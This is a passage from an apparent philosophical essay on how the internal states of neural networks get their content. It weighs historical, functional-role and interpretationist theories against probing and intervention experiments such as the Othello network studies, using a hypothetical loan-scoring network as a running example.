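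*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classes *gradient descent*, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, as cumulative selection on those weights, even though networks don't reproduce. Genetic mutations are random, whereas gradient descent makes whichever small changes would reduce the error fastest, but the paper argues that allowing a biased search does little harm. That seems right for theories of content, which need an effect to explain why a state is there but don't need the variation to be random. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that Nicholas Shea, whose theory descends from Millikan's, counts learning from feedback alongside natural selection as a process that can establish functions.

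Gradient descent changes all the weights together, so a state in a trained network might be a by-product of something useful, or might remain only because nothing removed it. For example, the network that learned to add still had its memorised answers while the circles were forming. Investigators therefore have to show, rather than assume, that each state's effect on the error helped to produce or preserve it.

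A network with random starting weights also has no representations for training to select. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects that teleological theories can explain what states represent in a system that already uses them, but not how the first such system arises, because a state can be selected for its use only if something already uses it. This matters less for someone studying a finished network, but the theories may not explain when during training a state began to represent anything.

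### The loan network again

Suppose the bank trained its network on loan officers' labels, and the 200 applicants who share the activation pattern were all in the training data. Here is one way of dividing them that fits the earlier counts:

| Officers' label | What the applicant did | Applicants | Output that training rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Defaulted | 140 | High risk |
| High risk | Repaid | 40 | High risk |
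| Not high risk | Defaulted | 10 | Not high risk |
| Not high risk | Repaid | 10 | Not high risk |

"Will default" and "officers would label this person high risk" give different answers for 50 of these people, the 40 in the second row and the 10 in the third. In all 50 cases, training rewarded the network for matching the officers' label. If training preserved the state because it reduced the training error, it did so because the state helped to predict those labels, which favours the second reading.

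But the officers were trying to pick out people who would default. A child whose parents sometimes call a fox a cat still learns a word for cats. Similarly, the network may have acquired a label for future defaulters along with 50 bad examples of how to apply it. Kripke's account supports this reading if the officers' intention anchors the label. If the label is instead anchored by what the labelled applicants have in common, it may mean only that officers judged them risky.

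Millikan's approach gives different answers depending on who uses the state. During training, the later layers used it to match labels. The bank uses it, through the score, to avoid bad loans, and keeps the network running because this works. Neither reading is right on Neander's approach, because the default hasn't happened when the network scores an applicant, so it can't have caused the state. The unnamed spending pattern can have caused it, and so has the same role as the small, dark, moving thing has for the frog.

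So the bank could have a perfect record of training and still not know which of these contents the state has. The record does narrow the choice. If the bank had trained the network on repayment records, the officers' opinions would not have affected training, and "will default" would be a much stronger candidate. Because the bank used the officers' labels, someone has to decide which part of the training history fixes the content, and more records would not settle that.

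### What to keep, and how people could lose it

An investigator who accepts a historical theory needs records of training that most work on activations does not require. The training data show which properties the network had a chance to tell apart. If the people in the data with the spending pattern were exactly the people who defaulted, training could not have favoured one property over the other. The labels need to come with the labellers' instructions, which are the best evidence of what the labellers meant to mark. The *objective*, the formula that training is meant to minimise or maximise, shows what counted as success.

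*Checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved during training, show when a state appeared and whether it improved the score at the time. An investigator with the training data and an early checkpoint can also repeat the rest of the training without certain examples. If the state still forms, those examples were not needed. Biologists can rarely do this with evolution, so historical theories are in one way easier to apply to networks than to animals.

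On this view, people can lose access to a network's content even if the network doesn't change. If a company deletes its training data, the state keeps whatever content its past gave it, but the best evidence of that content is gone. Synthetic data, which another model generates, lengthens the history that an investigator has to trace. Suppose a bank has no officers left to label new applicants, so it uses an older network instead. The new network's "high risk" might still get its content from the officers, as a name can keep referring to the same person when strangers pass it on, but an investigator now needs the records of both networks.

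Many language models have a link of this kind. After learning to predict text, they often go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people judge a model's answers, a separate network called a *reward model* learns to predict those judgements, and its scores guide further training. A state that forms at this stage might track either what people would approve of or what the reward model scores highly. The loan example has the same ambiguity, with the officers in place of the reward model.

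Retraining can also change what a state refers to. Cappelen and Dever discuss an example from Evans, in which a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village for good. Decades later a hermit settles nearby, and the few old villagers who remember Turnip mistake the hermit for him. They call the hermit "Turnip", and younger villagers pick up the name. The old villagers are mistaken about the man who left. But once they have died and everyone else uses the name for the hermit, it has become the hermit's name, although nobody decided to change it.

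Something similar could happen if the bank retrained its network on repayment records, and the same activation pattern survived but now helped to predict defaults. Some philosophers hold that recent selection determines a trait's function, which is why a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying. On that view, enough retraining would change the pattern's content from the officers' opinion to default, and last year's correct reading would become wrong. There may be no exact step at which this happens. It is also unclear whether a pattern keeps its content if retraining doesn't change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a suggestion that a trait keeps its function through a period without variation as long as it remains useful, and this could apply to networks too.

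### A thinker with no past

The best-known objection to historical theories is based on a thought experiment in Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a swamp and destroys Davidson's body, while by coincidence a dead tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson, who held a historical theory himself, concluded that Swampman "can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place", and doesn't mean anything by the sounds he makes. Many people find this conclusion absurd, since nobody who talked to Swampman could tell him from Davidson.

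Millikan had published a similar case in 1984. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), she argues that scientific categories group things that are alike for a reason. Studying one frog teaches us about other frogs because they share an ancestry, whereas Swampman resembles us by accident. Nothing in his past makes one use of his brain correct and another incorrect, so making "good cannibal soup" is as much its function as thinking is. Millikan therefore accepts that he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and so doesn't think at all.

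This is a reasonable defence, because few people have much confidence in their intuitions about a case as strange as Swampman. But Millikan requires an evolutionary past as well as individual learning, and under a theory that required biological evolution, no artificial network could have content. Davidson required less, writing in a footnote to the same essay that Swampman "simply needs time" to build up a history with the things around him. Landau and Keren explain that Shea gives a similar reply, in which Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires it as he learns from feedback and his successful ways of acting become stable.

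This reply suits networks that learn, and an ordinary trained network has a long history of learning. It is less helpful for a network whose weights came together by chance and never change, because that network never learns anything. But Shea also allows functions to come from contributions to a system's own persistence. If a bank found such a network and kept it only because its scores were useful, the network's states might gradually acquire content without any training.

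A stronger objection comes from scientific practice. In the abstract of a talk, the philosopher Cao points out that historical theories fit badly with neuroscience and psychology, where researchers freely posit representations without knowing how a system came to have them. Richmond (2025) develops this kind of point in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?* by using Swampman in a new way. Richmond accepts Millikan's argument that Swampman may not be a real example of a thinker, but uses him to test explanations. Neuroscientists sometimes find that an animal performs a task just as well without a brain area, and so learn that the task doesn't depend on that area. Similarly, we can imagine removing the history from an explanation that mentions representations. If the explanation works just as well, the history wasn't contributing to it.

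Some of the work on networks that add numbers seems to pass this test. Its account of how they combine points on a circle would be just as good if the weights had not come from training. But the account relies on knowing which number each input stands for, and the researchers knew that from how they built the data.

### Content from future corrections

In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) argues that theories like Dretske's have a deeper problem that appealing to more history won't fix. If a theory requires a state to correlate perfectly with its content during learning, it picks out a fairly definite content but rules out mistakes while the animal learns, and real animals make many. Allowing weaker correlation makes room for these mistakes but leaves the content indefinite. For example, a bird's state might correlate to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey,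 and small dark specks, all of which correlate with being fed.

Buckner's solution is to look at how the animal corrects itself. An animal that learns by prediction expects something, compares it with what happens, and revises its representations when the two don't match. A state represents whatever this process reliably tends to make it track more closely over time, so what counts as a mistake depends on what the animal can discover to be one. If the bird snaps at a drifting seed, is surprised by the taste and gets better at ignoring seeds, its state was probably about prey all along. If it never learns to tell seeds from prey, the state is better read as "small dark speck".

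Training a language model to predict text involves the same cycle of prediction, error and revision, so the theory applies naturally while training continues. It is harder to apply to a network with fixed weights, which can't revise them after a mistake. When the bank finds that its network has misjudged someone and retrains it, the bank has detected the error. Buckner's theory is about what whole agents can detect for themselves, so the network might have no forward-looking content, or only the bank and the network together might have it.

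Researchers could test how a state is changing by training the network further and measuring what the state comes to track more closely. For the loan network, the result would depend on the training data. More officers' labels would tend to bring the state closer to the officers' opinions, and more repayment records would bring it closer to default. If the bank has no plans to retrain the network, neither result is a better guide to what the state means today.

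## Reading content from what the network does with a state

If the bank never retrains its network, the state in the middle layer will keep affecting which applicants the network rejects. Many philosophers hold that a state's content depends on this present role, which includes what activates the state, what it affects, and why the resulting behaviour succeeds. An investigator can study most of this in the finished network, so on this view a company that deletes its training data destroys much less of the evidence than it would if content depended on training history.

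### Roles inside and outside the network

According to *functional-role* theories, a state gets its content from its connections with other states. The word "and" is a standard example. If accepting A and accepting B together lead a thinker into a certain state, and that state leads the thinker to accept A and to accept B, then the state means "A and B".

Connections inside the system are not enough to make a state represent a concept like debt. Suppose a film company owned a network with exactly the same weights as the bank's, but fed it numbers about viewers' habits instead of applicants' finances. The connections between states would be the same in both networks, yet nothing in the film company's network would be about loans. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) describes two usual ways to fix this. "Long-armed" theories also count connections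 that reach outside the system, to whatever causes its inputs and whatever its outputs affect. "Two-factor" theories still define a state's role by connections inside the system, and add a separate account of what the state refers to.

In Nicholas Shea's theory, a state represents a property if it carries information about that property and the information helps to explain how the system performs a task. Shea counts behaviour as a task if evolution, learning or a similar process has made it robust. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), also require both information about the world and a history of selection. These theories are closer to historical theories than they first appear, because they use a system's history to define success and a state's present role to identify which of its many correlations contributes to that success.

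### Content from matching structures

Some states carry information through their relations to one another. A driver learns very little from a single dot on a map, but the distances between the dots match the distances between towns. Philosophers call this kind of match a *structural correspondence*. A rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation, contains cells that are each most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other strongly, so the connections between the cells mirror the layout of the places. In several models of route planning, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal before the rat sets off.

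Such correspondences are easy to find. Iwan Williams, in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a faraway galaxy. Nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids. A correspondence gives a state content only if the system exploits it, and Williams, following Shea, divides exploitation into two requirements. First, later processing must respond to the relation inside the system. Slight differences in colour between neurons fail this test because nothing in the brain responds to them. Second, the system must do better at its task when the match is closer. The asteroid correspondence fails this test because a closer match would not help the frog do anything better.

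Williams applies this account to language models that have only received text. A thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller makes it seem unlikely that these models represent anything other than text. In it, a clever octopus taps an underwater cable between two stranded islanders, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It sends sensible replies about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut or any way to connect the word with one.

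Experiments have found many correspondences between these models and the world. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that prompts naming similar colours produce similar activations, although the match with the actual layout of colours was modest. Merullo and colleagues came closer to showing that models use such relations. When a model answered that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, one of its layers added a particular list of numbers to the activation. The team added the same list in other prompts, where the model had been about to name a country, which pushed it from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". Adding the list had no effect in 37% of cases, and it often raised the capital's ranking without changing the answer.

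Even when a model uses a relation, that relation may match the text rather than the world. "Warsaw" appears near "Poland" much as "Beijing" appears near "China", so a model that has captured these word statistics will also match the geography. Williams asks what would happen if Poland quietly moved its capital to Kraków and most people kept writing "Warsaw". A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong if its task was to name the capital, but right if its task was to predict what people write.

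Williams, like Shea, uses training to decide which task the model has. Training on text rewards likely continuations, whether or not they are true. A model might still represent the real capitals as a step towards its predictions, for instance to predict the mistakes of someone who knows little geography. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards some answers because people judge them to be true, so Williams thinks it can give a model tasks that involve facts about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree, and add that learning to predict text may be enough on its own in limited domains. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet key conditions of all the main theories of representation.

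*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues the opposite, that feedback only changes what a model's states represent from word statistics to human beliefs. This objection is hard to dismiss because feedback, like the loan officers' labels, rewards any mistake shared by the people who give it.

Williams proposes an experiment to find out which correspondence a model uses. Investigators would adjust its activations to match either the geography or the word statistics more closely, and see which adjustment helps more. Geography and word statistics differ for countries whose most-mentioned city is not the capital, such as Australia and Nigeria. Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2023. Pushing activations away from a city's true coordinates made two models much worse at naming its country, and pushing them towards the true coordinates helped slightly. But they made no corresponding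 adjustment for word statistics, so their result does not show which correspondence the models used.

### Three conditions and their tests

Harding turns the shared parts of these theories into tests that researchers can run, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a version of them to define representation. We divide the network at some layer, so that the earlier layers turn each input into an activation and the later layers turn the activation into an output. The activations represent a property if they meet three conditions:

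1. **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. To test this, researchers train a probe to predict the property from the activations and check that it succeeds on inputs outside its training data.
2. **Use.** The later layers use that information to perform the task. To test this, researchers make an "ablate" intervention, which leaves probes less certain about the property but hardly changes what probes predict about other properties. The output should get worse.
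3. **Misrepresentation.** An activation can be wrong about the property. To test this, researchers take an input that the network handles badly and make a "correct" intervention, which moves the probes towards the truth about the property and again leaves other properties alone. If the activation was misrepresenting the input, the output should improve.

The first condition has a mathematical form. The *entropy* of a property, H(Z), measures how uncertain we are about it on average, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation h. The *mutual information* is the difference:

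I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

The condition requires the mutual information to be high enough. Researchers usually can't calculate it exactly, but they can use a probe to find a lower bound. The probe's average error, on the standard measure, is at least H(Z | h), so H(Z) minus that error is at most the mutual information.

For the other two conditions, researchers would ideally know how the later layers decode the activation. Since they don't, Harding uses probes as stand-ins, preferring probes that are no more complicated than necessary. The interventions should work on every plausible probe, and the output must change in the expected way. Suppose a model gives a 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are" after "the man with the children". If we remove information about whether the subject is singular, the two words should become about equally likely. If the model switched to "was" instead, that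 might count as a worse answer, but it would not show that the model had been using information about number.

To apply the tests to the loan network, suppose that among the 800 applicants without the activation pattern, 50 default, loan officers would label 20 "high risk", and none has the unnamed spending pattern. Each property then applies to 200 of the 1,000 applicants, so we are equally uncertain about all three before we check whether an applicant has the activation pattern.

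| Property | Uncertainty before seeing the state | Uncertainty after | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will default | 0.72 bits | 0.43 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Officers would label "high risk" | 0.72 bits | 0.23 bits | 0.49 bits |
| Has the spending pattern | 0.72 bits | 0 bits | 0.72 bits |

In the first row, the default rate is 75% among the 200 applicants with the state, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about each of them. The rate is only about 6% among the other 800, which leaves 0.34 bits. The average over all 1,000 is 0.43 bits. All three properties pass the information test if the correlations hold for new applicants. A spending pattern pieced together to fit these particular 200 people would probably fail on new applicants.

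Suppose the network rates exactly these 200 people as high risk. Its ratings are right about repayment for 900 applicants, the 150 with the state who default and the 750 without it who repay. Researchers blur the information about default in the 200 activations while keeping the other probes' readings the same. The network now rates 60 of the 200 as low risk, of whom 45 default, so the number of correct ratings falls to 870. A random change of the same size alters only two or three ratings, so the network was using the information about default. If blurring the spending pattern changes almost nothing, the network wasn't using that pattern, despite the perfect correlation.

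For the third test, the researchers take the 50 people who have the state but repay, and move each activation until the probes predict repayment. The network now rates 35 of them as low risk, and the number of correct ratings rises from 900 to 935. By this test, the state had misrepresented those 35 people as future defaulters. The researchers can't make a corresponding correction for the spending pattern, because each of these applicants has either both the state and the pattern or neither. Harding requires only that error be possible in principle, so somebody would have to look for an applicant who has one without the other.

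But suppose the officers would have labelled 28 of those 35 people "high risk". The ratings would then match the officers' labels for 960 applicants before the correction and 939 after it. The correction improves the network if its task is to predict default but makes it worse if its task is to match the officers, so we can't use the test to determine what the state represents until we know the task.

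Harding lets the investigator stipulate the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful as explanations. It also rejects the misrepresentation condition, because a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to reliable success at a particular task. Williams would get the task from the training history, but this network's history doesn't settle whether the labels were about default or about the officers' opinions. Stipulating the task is reasonable for an engineer who wants to fix the bank's mistakes, but it doesn't tell Lucie what the network represented about her.

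### A network that learned a board game

The best-known experiment of this kind came shortly before Harding's paper. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

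The network was trained to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, without being given a board or any rules. Each move was written as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square where players can place a disc. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A version trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well, so the network had not simply memorised games.

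Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each square of the board to tell from the network's activations whether that square was black, white or empty. A *linear* probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, was wrong at least 20% of the time, only slightly better than the same kind of probe on an untrained network. A *non-linear* probe, itself a small neural network, was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

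To find out whether the network used this information, they changed its activations partway through a game until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

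These results meet Harding's first two conditions, and the intervention also artificially produced a kind of misrepresentation. No disc in the actual game had changed colour, but the network output moves that would have been legal if one had. A test of its natural mistakes would start from a game where the network outputs an illegal move and check whether correcting its representation of one square fixes the move.

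In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to label each square "mine, yours or empty", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black, white or empty". The accuracy of linear probes at the best layer rose from 75% to 99.6%, so the network stored the board in a simpler form than the need for a non-linear probe had suggested.

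The change matters because the network predicts moves for both players in turn. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 when a disc is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours". When Black is about to move, 1 means black, and one move later it means white. To recover the colour, a probe would have to multiply this number by another that depends on whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't do that. A weighted sum can still pick out empty squares. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised all of those and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 75%.

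The simpler description also made the network easier to control. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a single list of numbers to the activation at each layer, which cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also remove a disc from the network's board, which cut the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. However, Li and colleagues' more laborious method of changing colours got the errors down to 0.12, so the success of the interventions gives little reason to prefer one description over the other. Better evidence comes from the attention step, where some components attended only to alternate moves, and so only to one player's moves.

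Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers risk "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Black and white are the obvious categories for a spectator, but a player mostly needs to know which discs are their own and which are the opponent's. As with the network that multiplied by adding exponents, part of the apparent complexity came from the categories researchers had used. The network's board had a simple description in familiar categories, although the first linear probes did not reveal it. Already knowing that there was a board to look for helped the researchers enormously, and nobody can tell them in the same way what to look for in a large language model.

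Othello is also an easy case for the claim that a network can represent more than its text. The games consisted of random legal moves, so the likely continuations were exactly the legal ones. Ordinary writing contains errors, lies and fiction, so a model often predicts it better by departing from the facts.

The network's representation of the board does not explain everything the network does. From about halfway through a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. With few empty squares left, the network may use shortcuts that don't need the whole board. But changing the represented board still changed the predictions in these late positions, so the network may combine shortcuts with a method that uses the board.

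### How specific is the content?

Knowing a state's role often doesn't settle exactly how to describe its content. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates the gravity between two objects and has a neuron whose output is the square of the distance between them. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The neuron has the same causes and effects under either description, and the calculation succeeds for the same reason.

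Shea's theory, like Millikan's, rules out "something small, dark and moving" as the content of the frog's state. But it still doesn't settle whether the content is "fly" or "nutritious object", because every fly that fed the frog's ancestors was also nutritious.

Harding acknowledges that the three conditions don't settle exactly what a state represents. If two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can change the information about one without changing the other, there may be no fact about which of them the network represents. Williams and colleagues suggest that researchers can often tolerate this ambiguity. *Sparse autoencoders*, tools that split activations into many directions of which only a few are active at a time, produce finer or coarser sets of features depending on the experimenter's settings. The best level of detail may depend on what researchers want to do,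 though they often see this variation as a failure to find the one true set.

This answer is convincing when the candidates differ only in detail, like distance and its square. It is less convincing in the bank example, where "will default" and "officers would call this person risky" imply different things about whether an applicant deserved to be turned down.

### Whether a different system could share our concepts

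If a state's content is its *whole* role, any difference in role is a difference in content. Someone who learns that dogs can't digest chocolate would then have a new concept of dogs, and no two people would have the same concept. A language model connects "coffee" with millions of sentences but has never tasted it, so its concept would differ from ours even more. This view therefore implies, without any experiment, that nearly every state in every network has alien content.

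One reply is that only part of a state's role fixes its content. That seems right, but there is no accepted way to say which part. Two-factor theories are more promising because they allow states with different roles to refer to the same thing. For example, the Clock and the Pizza methods combine numbers in different ways, but their states refer to the same numbers.

Another reply is that networks can have similar concepts without having identical ones. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had challenged Paul Churchland to explain how networks with different numbers of neurons could have any concepts in common. Churchland answered in 1998 that we can compare the distances between states within each network. If "dog" is close to "wolf" and far from "teapot" in both, their concepts are similar even if no neuron in one corresponds to any neuron in the other. We can also compare networks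 with people this way. Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues, in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), found that larger language models were structurally more similar to recordings of brain activity in people reading or listening. However, researchers need to check such similarities against chance, as Gröger and colleagues did for large models.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models form concepts, but that their understanding is radically different from ours, partly because they run several mechanisms in parallel. The Othello network may be a small example, if it uses both the board and a shortcut to find the same legal moves. That would be an unfamiliar way to play, but "mine", "yours" and "empty" would still be concepts that any human player has.

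## Reading content from what interpreters can come to know

Several descriptions of the bank's middle-layer state are consistent with both the training record and the state's present role. Some philosophers think a state's content is whatever the best overall interpretation of the system assigns to it. On this view, a theory of content has to explain what makes one interpretation better than another.

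### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

This approach began with language. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language using only what its speakers say and do, a task he called *radical translation*. If the speakers say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, the linguist will probably write down "rabbit". But the speakers would behave in the same way if the word meant a brief stage of a rabbit's life, or a part still attached to a rabbit. Quine argued that translators could disagree about such things even though their translations fit all the behaviour equally well, and that no further fact would make one of them right. Egan (2018) points out in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models* that frogs raise the same problem, since a frog would eat as well with a detector of attached fly parts as with a detector of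 flies.

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, adds that an interpreter can't begin without assuming something about the speaker's beliefs. What people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. The friend may have misjudged the mast, but if they have good eyesight and a clear view, they more likely use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. The *principle of charity* extends this reasoning to everything a speaker says. Interpreters should choose a translation that makes most of the speaker's beliefs true, as far as the interpreters can tell, and leave room for mistakes they can explain. Davidson thought they had no choice about this, because nobody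 can identify a mistake until they have translated a good deal correctly.

As Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to work from, whereas David Lewis's knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what happens inside him, and must work out from those facts what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis also refined the principle of charity. The interpreter should attribute to Karl the beliefs that it would make sense to hold on his evidence, including any errors that anyone in his position would make, and Karl's beliefs and desires should together make sense of his actions.

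Daniel Dennett gave an account of what makes such interpretations true. We often predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. According to Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), a pattern is really present in data if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every point, even if the description gets some points wrong. On this account, beliefs are real patterns in behaviour. Two interpreters might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and both patterns would be real. A pattern can also be real when nobody has noticed it, so this version of interpretationism allows for content that people have missed.

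### A log of what a system believes and wants

In Chalmers's version of Lewis's task for AI, an interpreter starts from a network's weights, activations, history and surroundings, and has to work out its *propositional attitudes*, such as believing, wanting or thinking it likely that something is the case. A list of active concepts is not enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The interpreter also has to know the system's attitude to the proposition, since the system might represent that banks often refuse loans to some group as a fact about the world or as a goal.

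The ideal result would be what Chalmers calls a thought log, a running record of these attitudes. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then the goal of making that move.

Nobody can produce a general log like this yet. Feng and colleagues came fairly close in a small, artificial setting, where their probes recovered facts such as "Greg lives in Italy". The probes identified the names and countries in a model's activations and then matched each name to its country, but the researchers had to choose those categories beforehand. It can also be hard to say what a model believes. Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and even its travel advice for visitors to the tower was to fly there. But when other researchers gave the edited model "Rome has a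 tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the first claim would normally accept the second, so the edit may have given the model only a habit with certain words, rather than a belief about the tower.

Each entry in Lewis's version of the log ended with a sentence in our language or in Karl's. Chalmers would also allow propositions that neither language can express, and suggests inventing notation to capture them as well as possible. On this view, people might not yet be able to write down the correct interpretation of a network.

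### Content as an explanatory gloss

Egan gives scientists' talk of content a more modest role. In her main example, David Marr's theory of early vision, the visual system smooths the pattern of light on the retina and calculates where brightness changes sharply. Vision scientists call the resulting structure EDGE. Egan argues that the theory would be complete without this name. It specifies a mathematical function, the steps that compute it, and the structures and processes involved. It also includes the fact that, in our surroundings, sharp changes in brightness usually occur at physical boundaries such as the edges of objects. Together these explain how an animal sees and why it sometimes fails to. Egan considers the statement "this structure represents an edge" a *gloss* on the theory, a convenient way to connect the calculation with the ability people wanted to explain.

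The best gloss depends on what someone is trying to explain. A biologist who studies how frogs fit into their environment might say that the frog's state represents flies, while one who studies how its eyes work might prefer "small, dark, moving thing". Misrepresentation is also part of the gloss. In dim light, the visual system may perform its usual calculation on a shadow, and we count the result as a mistake because we have glossed it as representing an edge.

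Egan makes an exception for *mathematical content*, the numbers or other mathematical objects that a mechanism's inputs and outputs stand for. This content is essential to the mechanism, because one that computed a different function would be a different mechanism. The film company's network with the bank's weights would have the same mathematical content as the bank's network, but only the bank's network would have a gloss about loans.

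An engineer who wants to know why the network repeats the loan officers' mistakes could therefore interpret its state as "officers would label this person high risk", and a manager forecasting losses could interpret the same state as "will default", without contradicting each other. This fits how researchers talk. Lucie could still find out which facts in her application activated the state, but she would not get a single correct answer about what the state represented.

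A gloss is useful only if somebody understands it. Egan says that candidates for this kind of content must be salient or tractable, so no gloss could be beyond all human understanding. People could still fail to understand the mathematics or to notice what the state responds to in the world.

### Whose knowledge counts

Interpreters who apply charity only by making beliefs true can misread what someone is thinking about. Cappelen and Dever retell an example from Timothy Williamson's *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) in which Alex thinks he can read people's characters from their faces. He looks at Bea and judges that she is, say, loyal, patient and shy. Bea is none of these, but Ceres, a stranger in New Zealand, is all three. Alex also believes that the woman he is thinking about is in front of him. Three of his four beliefs are true if "she" in his thoughts refers to Ceres, and only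 one is true if it refers to Bea, but he is obviously thinking about Bea.

Williamson proposes maximising knowledge instead of true belief. Nobody can learn a person's character by Alex's method, so if he were thinking about Ceres, his three true beliefs would be lucky guesses and he would know nothing about her. If he is thinking about Bea, he knows one thing, that she is in front of him, because he can see her. Knowledge of this kind depends on causal contact, which would explain why names and pronouns so often refer to things speakers are causally linked to, as Kripke's theory requires.

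Williamson's principle concerns the knowledge of the person being interpreted, but Cappelen and Dever change it to concern the knowledge of the *interpreter*. They argue that our own knowledge is what matters because we attribute content to AI systems mainly to learn things from them. A bank, for example, doesn't need to ask whether SmartCredit knows anything. They also use the principle to choose between theories of content, and the chosen theory then assigns contents to particular states. They adopt the principle without much argument, since justifying it would require another level of theory. They leave open that AI systems with interests of their own might use a different principle to interpret one another, or us.

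Their example of bitcoin speculators shows how content would then depend on the interpreter's situation. Suppose SmartCredit often makes confident mistakes about speculators but is reliable about everyone else. One theory of content implies that its output means "high risk". A rival theory implies that it means "either a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk person who isn't one", so flagging a safe speculator would not be a mistake. A bank with many speculators among its customers would avoid many false beliefs by using the rival theory, but a bank with hardly any would learn more about nearly everybody by reading the output as "high risk". The bank's rules also matter. If it never lends to speculators, it needs SmartCredit only for people like Lucie, and "high risk" is a good reason to refuse her, while "speculator or high risk" is not.

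So two banks could own identical networks with identical training records, and the networks' outputs could still have different contents because the banks had different customers or lending rules. This may be acceptable for deciding how to use an output, but it is much less attractive for explaining how the network produced it, because a rule that a bank adopts on Tuesday can't have affected a calculation on Monday.

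In *ChatGPT Does Not Mean Anything, Yet*, Kim draws a more drastic conclusion from the same principle, that GPT-4's outputs had no meaning because users gained no knowledge from them. On one common view, a belief counts as knowledge only if the way it was formed could not easily have led the person to a false belief. Kim cites experiments from 2023 in which GPT-4 abandoned correct answers when challenged with absurd arguments, and misapplied mathematical theories that it had described correctly. Users did not know where it was unreliable, so by this standard they gained no knowledge even from its correct answers.

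Those experiments are a poor guide to today's much more reliable models. The inference also has a gap. If no theory of content would give users any knowledge, all the theories tie, which does not show that the outputs are meaningless. But Kim has found that the principle has an odd consequence, which is that the same sentence on a screen could become meaningful because somebody published a study of when the model could be trusted.

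### The pattern that nobody can think about

The loan-scoring network from earlier shows what the principle implies for alien content. Its middle-layer state is active for 200 of the 1,000 applicants. Suppose a bank employee adopts one reading of that state and forms the matching belief about each of those 200 applicants.

| Reading of the state | True beliefs | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| This person will default | 150 | 50 |
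| Officers would label this person "high risk" | 180 | 20 |
| This person has the spending pattern, while nobody can think about it | 0 | 0 |
| This person has the spending pattern, once the employee can recognise it | 200 | 0 |

Not all these true beliefs are knowledge. If a sign is wrong a quarter of the time, the employee can't know from it that a particular person will default. But the employee can know that the person has about a 75% chance of defaulting, compared with 20% for applicants in general.

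The spending pattern fits all 200 applicants, but that doesn't support reading the state as representing the pattern. To know that Lucie has the pattern, someone must believe that she has it, which requires some way of thinking about the pattern. As long as nobody has one, this reading adds nothing to anyone's knowledge, and any reading that adds even a little ranks above it. This holds even if training records and interventions both point to the pattern.

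Inventing a word for "whatever this state detects" makes little difference. The employee could then truly believe that all 200 people have this property, but that would only amount to believing that the state is active, which researchers could already measure.

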